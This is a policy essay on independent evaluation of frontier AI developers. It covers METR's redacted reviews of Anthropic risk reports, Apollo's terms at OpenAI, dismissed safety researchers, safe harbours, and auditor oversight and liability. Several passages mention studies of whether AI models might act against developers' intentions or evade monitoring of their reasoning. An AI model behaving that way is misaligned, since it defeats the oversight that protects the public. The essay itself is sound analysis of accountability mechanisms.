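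METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same rights, also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

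McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

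Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, had argued for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay, accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence:

1. Developers can copy each other's safety practices. Competitors find it hard to share details in private, for social and legal reasons, so they learn mostly from what others publish.
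2. Scientists outside the companies can help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain less from fast progress.
3. Outsiders can judge the evaluators. If a report contains only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one.

McCandlish's argument works best against Cotra's first reason, because competitors would learn from this evidence how to speed up. The argument would be weak if applied to a detailed account of how a developer monitors its agents, which would more likely help competitors become safer. The redactions weaken her third reason most. METR's conclusion was unwelcome enough that few people would suspect it of flattering Anthropic, but if METR had found no speed-up and published as little evidence, readers would have had much more reason for doubt.

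A regulator or a second evaluator could read the unredacted version under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This would provide an independent check on METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors. It would do little to address Cotra's second reason, since most scientists still couldn't read the unredacted version.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

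Apollo Research plans to publish two reports on its work inside OpenAI. One will cover what training encouraged models to do, and the other will cover tests, use inside the company, and whether anyone would notice a model working against OpenAI. Both will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess. thezvi quotes the rules on what else the reports may include.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

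| Arrangement | What the developer may have removed | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's spring pilot | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted only what it thought highly relevant |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories set in advance | What it thinks of the redactions |
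| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's embedded terms limit which subjects it may redact, and OpenAI's limit its reasons for redacting. A limit on reasons is harder to enforce. If Apollo had made the invented finding about monitoring, OpenAI could ask it to remove the 40% figure on the grounds that it came from confidential tests. Apollo might suspect that the real reason was embarrassment but could hardly prove it. With a list of subjects, the two sides can argue about whether the list covers the figure without guessing at motives.

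Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken, and one engineer's complaint may not describe the whole company. An attestation is also stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, because OpenAI would be accountable if the attestation were false.

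Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that reviewers often close alarms without reading them. To get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. It can leave out the engineer's name, but OpenAI chose the employees Apollo may interview and could probably guess which of them knew about the alarms. Apollo could avoid exposing the engineer by finding records of how long each alarm stayed open, if it has access to them. Otherwise it has to drop the point or risk exposing its source.

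### Why employees must be able to speak

An embedded evaluator can have access to thousands of documents and not know which ones matter. An employee who works with the monitoring system every day can tell the evaluator in five minutes where to look. This works only if the employee doesn't expect to be punished for it.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

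Each of them described the reasons in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his post as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

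Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers told OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

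Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. An early statement, which thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes from The Wall Street Journal, accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. On 9 October its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not describe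 the breach, saying they generally keep employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers may not know everything OpenAI found, and OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone could check. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less critical.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is a secondhand account from one dismissed employee, but anyone at OpenAI who read that Korbak lost his job over how he talked to METR, and who doesn't know what he did wrong, has a good reason to say less to METR.

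Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but it did not. A research leader said in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, but all three researchers thought the terms were too weak.

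OpenAI could reduce the fear with little effort by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's rule is easy to follow, since employees can treat METR's team as colleagues except on a few listed subjects. An employee who follows such a rule can cite it if a manager later objects. The rule would work better with the private interviews METR has proposed, because an employee may worry that the manager hasn't read the rule.

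### Researchers nobody invited

People outside these agreements can publish what they like about a model that is for sale, but the developer may close their accounts or sue them. In March 2024, researchers including Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and Kevin Klyman published an open letter asking AI companies to protect such work. More than 350 people eventually signed it.

The terms of service for popular models often prohibited safety research, according to a post on the Knight First Amendment Institute's blog. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware 500 times to measure how often it complies looks much like a criminal who wants the malware. The company might suspend the account without giving a reason or a chance to appeal, so a researcher who needs the account for other projects may decide not to take the risk.

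American law added to the danger, because a company might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under the part of copyright law that restricts getting around technical protections. The group noted that OpenAI had already accused The New York Times of hacking its model when it asked a court to dismiss the newspaper's lawsuit. Several companies protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but generally didn't extend that protection to research on whether a model gives dangerous or biased answers.

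The group proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research if the researcher followed established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend the researcher's account or otherwise block the work. Both would apply even if the results embarrassed the company.

Someone who wants malware could claim to be a researcher. The proposal deals with this fairly well for lawsuits, because a court can examine afterwards whether the person obeyed the law and reported the flaw. Account suspensions are harder, since automatic systems often act before anyone knows the user's purpose. The group suggested that independent third parties could help review researchers in advance, or at least hear appeals against suspensions. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge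 good faith in their policies on security research, so a researcher had to trust the company she was about to criticise.

Some companies offered partial protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if people properly disclosed the flaws they found, but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

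The EU Code of Practice has since added a partial safe harbour by banning retaliation against outside evaluators who publish tests of a released model. This is firmer than a company policy, which the company can change at will. But the protection is tied to the free access that the Code requires, so it doesn't appear to cover someone who tests a model through an ordinary paid subscription.

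## Who checks the evaluators, and what companies must do with findings

Freedom to publish protects careless evaluators as well as careful ones. When an evaluator reports that a developer's safeguards work, readers usually can't repeat the tests, so they need somebody else to check the evaluator's methods. The United States has had such a check on financial auditors since the Enron scandal, and several proposals for AI are modeled on it. But even a well-supervised evaluator can't make a developer act on a finding. That requires a separate duty to respond, and frontier developers have few such duties.

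### How the US inspects its auditors

An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board's inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. They pick some of the firm's audits, partly at random and partly because the client looks risky. They then read the working papers on selected topics and question the people who did the work, rather than redoing the whole audit.

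The inspectors' most serious finding is that a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. According to the board's staff, inspectors found this in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. At the Big Four firms the rate was 20%, down from 26%. These figures don't show how many companies published false accounts. Inspectors select audits where they expect problems, so their sample is worse than average, and a company's accounts can be right even if its auditor gathered too little evidence to confirm it.

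The board can fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration. It is more lenient about weaknesses in a firm's internal quality control. It keeps those criticisms confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then.

Inspection works badly if firms know which audits the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained the board's confidential inspection lists, with help from former board employees who had joined the firm, and improved their working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspection can also be slow to stop a bad firm. BF Borgers was registered with the board while its work went into more than 1,500 company filings. The Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred the firm over that work in May 2024, calling it a "sham audit mill".

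### Does inspection improve audits?

The fall in the deficiency rate is weak evidence, since the rate depends on which audits the inspectors choose, and firms may only have improved their paperwork. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) offers better evidence. It compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with auditors in countries that had refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in America. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

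In a 2017 paper, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that auditors gave more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors had found more deficiencies in their internal-control audits. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and countries that keep foreign inspectors out may differ in other ways. Still, both results are consistent with those of the re-checks in Gujarat.

Accounting inspectors can use detailed standards to judge whether an auditor gathered enough evidence, but AI inspectors would lack such standards. An AI inspector could easily check whether an evaluator tested the model version it named and kept the transcripts. Judging whether 500 attempts to extract dangerous advice were enough would be much harder.

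### An inspectorate for AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. They also want a tiered accreditation programme with specialty endorsements, and ask companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public analyses of how good existing audits are.

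Kalkar and colleagues describe a "designation and oversight body" that would decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation (IVO) and keep checking those it had approved. It could be private, like the nonprofit ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees. It shouldn't carry out evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest.

| Stage | What Kalkar and colleagues propose | Invented example |
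|---|---|---|
| Entry | The body checks expertise and quality management, and approves an evaluator only for certain kinds of work | A firm approved to assess classroom tutors can't assess hacking ability |
| Proficiency tests | An accredited provider tests individual evaluators | Evaluators receive ten models, some with a planted flaw |
| Inspection | The body examines randomly chosen assignments, high-stakes ones and those that draw credible complaints | Inspectors compare a report with the original transcripts |
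| Repeat evaluation | A second evaluator with no part in the original work reviews disputed findings | Another team reruns the virology tests |
| Sanctions | Correction deadlines, new analysis at the evaluator's expense, a pause on new work and finally loss of status | An evaluator that twice overstated its results gets no new assignments |

Suppose five of the ten models in the example have the planted flaw and five don't. The sound models matter because an evaluator could otherwise pass by condemning everything. Someone guessing at random would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time. However, the test shows only that evaluators can use a method, which may itself be poor. Kalkar and colleagues therefore also want research institutions to check what each method can establish, as forensic scientists have done for methods of examining evidence. Where no reliable method exists, they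 want the IVO to say so.

Random inspection would often miss bad work at a busy evaluator. If an evaluator completes 20 assessments a year and does four of them badly, inspectors who pick three at random have a 51% chance of finding a bad one. But frontier models get so few assessments that an inspectorate could probably read the records of all of them.

Repeat evaluation has a precedent in British finance, where the regulator can require an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for repeat evaluations from a reserve. Companies would fund it, but neither they nor the original evaluator could block its use. Repeating an evaluation also requires the original model, so developers would have to keep a copy of every version that evaluators tested, together with its safeguards and tools.

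Inspectors could also check evaluators' security. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but developers sharing their secrets might want more than METR's own assurance. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body or a contractor check evaluators' security, and would take IVO status away from organisations that mishandled confidential information.

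### Getting status and losing it

Kalkar and colleagues report that would-be IVOs must obtain official status by 2028 under California's approval scheme. Their comparison of state measures lists no grounds for revoking that status in California. It lists two for Ohio's bill, under which the state attorney general could revoke an IVO's licence if its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. The second ground suits AI well, since a test that was demanding in 2026 may be trivial for models two years later.

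Revocation is hard when there are few evaluators. If only two organisations can test a model's skill in virology, removing one gives the other a monopoly, and an oversight body may tolerate poor work to avoid this. The milder sanctions matter because the body can use them without losing an evaluator. A government could also abuse the power to revoke, for example by using a paperwork fault to remove an evaluator that had criticised a favoured company. Evaluators would therefore need published criteria for revocation and a right of appeal.

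Both papers come from people with an interest in these schemes. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions helped write the AVERI paper, and all four organisations could win work or status if audits became normal. Kalkar and her co-authors are affiliated with organisations including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, and extending verification from frontier models to everyday uses would create far more work of the kind they favour. Entry criteria based on today's best practice could also protect established evaluators from newcomers. However, both papers propose inspections and sanctions for evaluators themselves, which an industry seeking only more business would not ask for.

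### Liability for evaluators

A developer might sue an evaluator over a critical report, and a person harmed by an AI system might sue the evaluator for wrongly calling the system safe. Applying the same rule to both lawsuits will usually produce the wrong result in one of them.

| Rule | Effect on false assurance | Effect on honest criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Complete immunity | Deters nothing | Evaluators can criticise freely |
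| Immunity except for wilful misconduct | Deters lies but not carelessness | Strong protection |
| Liability to anyone for negligence | Deters carelessness, if the evaluator can pay | A developer can threaten an expensive lawsuit |
| Protection only for evaluators who follow good practice | Deters careless work | Protects careful evaluators, if the standard is clear |

The federal discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act takes the second approach. Suppose an evaluator plans 2,000 tests of a system that suggests drug doses, but runs only 20, sees no errors and calls the system reliable. Under the draft, a harmed patient would have to prove wilful misconduct, which is difficult if the evaluator was merely in a hurry.

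Courts have also worried about exposing auditors to too much liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued after relying on accounts that an auditor had approved for an insolvent rubber importer. New York's highest court left auditors liable for fraud but refused to make them liable to every such lender for negligence, fearing "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An AI evaluator would face the same problem on a larger scale, because millions of people may use a model it has assessed.

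Liability also depends on what the assessor agreed to check. The German inspection firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. Germany's highest civil court then rejected one patient's claim, but a Paris appeal court held the firm liable for negligence in 2021. An evaluator that reviews only a developer's documents could likewise argue that it never agreed to test the model.

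A small evaluator can't pay for a catastrophe. If it has $5 million and its mistake contributes to $1 billion of damage, it loses at most $5 million. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers would have a reason to check the evaluator's work before setting a premium. But heavy liability could make evaluators unwilling to call anything safe, or lead them to excessively qualify every conclusion.

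Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for evaluators who follow established best practice, provided it doesn't leave a "liability gap". Dividing the protection by who is suing would be more precise. A law could stop a developer from suing over a finding unless the evaluator knew it was false or had broken a valid duty of secrecy. People the assessment was supposed to protect could still sue for negligence, up to an insured limit. False assurance would then be riskier for an evaluator than honest criticism, reversing the incentive created by depending on the developer for future work.

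### What METR found in a survey of 16 people

A finding can be adverse without showing that a model is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of what the model could do unaided had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

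METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found several weaknesses in this evidence:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so somebody who thought the chance was 1% gave the same answer as somebody who thought it was 49%.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but didn't do the same with those whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
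- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this person as a no.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them 19% of the time.

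METR's more serious objection was to the argument itself. Ruling out full automation didn't rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing people altogether. For example, it could run all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Similarly, PCAOB inspectors sometimes fault an auditor's evidence without saying that the accounts are wrong.

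METR published two versions of the review. The original covered the report as METR had received it, and the updated one assumed two corrections that METR expected from Anthropic: a disclosure that one employee had never directly answered, and the word "modest" in the description of the improvements. Those changes satisfied METR about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but its criticisms of the survey's design and of the reasoning remained. METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the original. METR was right to publish both, because an evaluator that releases only the corrected version hides what its review achieved and what the developer first got wrong.

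Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. The process ran from 6 March to 8 May. METR noted that its conclusions didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

### The reviews of October and November

METR reached another split verdict in October, on a different part of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions.

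Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Safety that depends on limited capability may not last as long as safety that comes from effective training and safeguards, because the next model could be more capable.

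METR had far more access for its November work on automated research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Readers of the public version couldn't have known that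 the estimate was so close to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The accompanying study, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the scores couldn't show whether the pace had at least doubled. METR also admitted that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Those changes are a good reason to have a second evaluator examine the same material, especially as Anthropic redacted so much of it.

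On the day METR published, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

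The dates don't establish that METR forced the admission. METR may have hastened it, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. In August, Anthropic had privately considered it plausible that it was past a factor of two, and it had been studying the same data as METR. The filing also isn't a concession that the July models had crossed the threshold, because the policy covers expected acceleration as well as acceleration that has already happened.

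### What a company could have to do next

No outside body required Anthropic to answer METR's criticisms. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the company's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Legislators could impose one or more of four duties.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Best suited to | Main weakness |
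|---|---|---|---|
| Written reply | Accept each finding or explain why not | Any important finding | The reply can be empty |
| Correction deadline | Fix the problem by a set date and allow a retest | A specific flaw | The developer may fix only the cases tested |
| Notice to a regulator | Send officials the full report, including redacted parts | Disputed or confidential findings | Officials may lack the skill or power to act |
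| Halt | Stop releasing or using the model until the problem is resolved | Severe harm that is hard to reverse | False alarms are expensive |

The EU already requires a large online platform whose audit isn't fully positive to adopt a report within one month that says how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so. If this rule had applied to Anthropic in May, it would have had to say in its reply whether its next employee survey would include an answer option lower than "<50%". That would have taken almost no effort, and METR could have checked the next report against the reply.

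A deadline for fixing a problem should come with a retest. Otherwise outsiders have only the developer's word that it fixed the problem, as with the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator test each correction, check whether it broke anything else, and keep unresolved problems visible in the record. Legislators could also copy the PCAOB, which publishes a criticism if the firm hasn't dealt with it within a year. A year would be far too long for an AI model, but thirty days might be reasonable for a flaw in monitoring.

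Notifying a regulator is most useful when the public can't see the evidence. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full November report. A standing duty to send such reports to a regulator would be quicker than a subpoena and wouldn't depend on politicians being interested.

A duty to halt is the only one of these duties that directly stops exposure to the danger, and it is the hardest to design. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, two of them dangerous, and an evaluator catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the evaluator would stop 1.6 dangerous releases and 3.8 safe ones a year. If a second evaluator with the same error rates and independent mistakes had to agree, they would stop only about 0.4 safe releases, but also only about 1.3 dangerous ones. One compromise is to require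 a pause of a few weeks after the first evaluator's finding and have the second evaluator decide whether it continues.

Giving evaluators the power to stop a release would also give developers a much stronger reason to influence them, so it would be safer to leave that decision to a regulator. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has floated a draft bill that would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. None of METR's reviews of Anthropic would have met that test. METR found that the risk was low but that the company hadn't adequately justified that conclusion.

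For findings of that kind, the law has to settle who bears the burden of proof. If regulators must prove danger before they act, a developer with a poor safety case can continue and has little reason to collect evidence that might count against it. Requiring the developer to prove safety means that a harmless model can be delayed because its safety case is inadequate. Kalkar and colleagues move towards the second position by treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid evaluation result, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. Regulators could respond to that result with a moderate measure, such as a deadline for better evidence, and reserve halts for cases where the possible harm is severe.

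Halting a model's release would do little about the risk METR examined in November, because AI speeds up research inside the company, where a developer can use a model for months without selling it. To address that risk, a regulator would also need the power to restrict internal use, and would need to learn of the finding while the company was still using the model.
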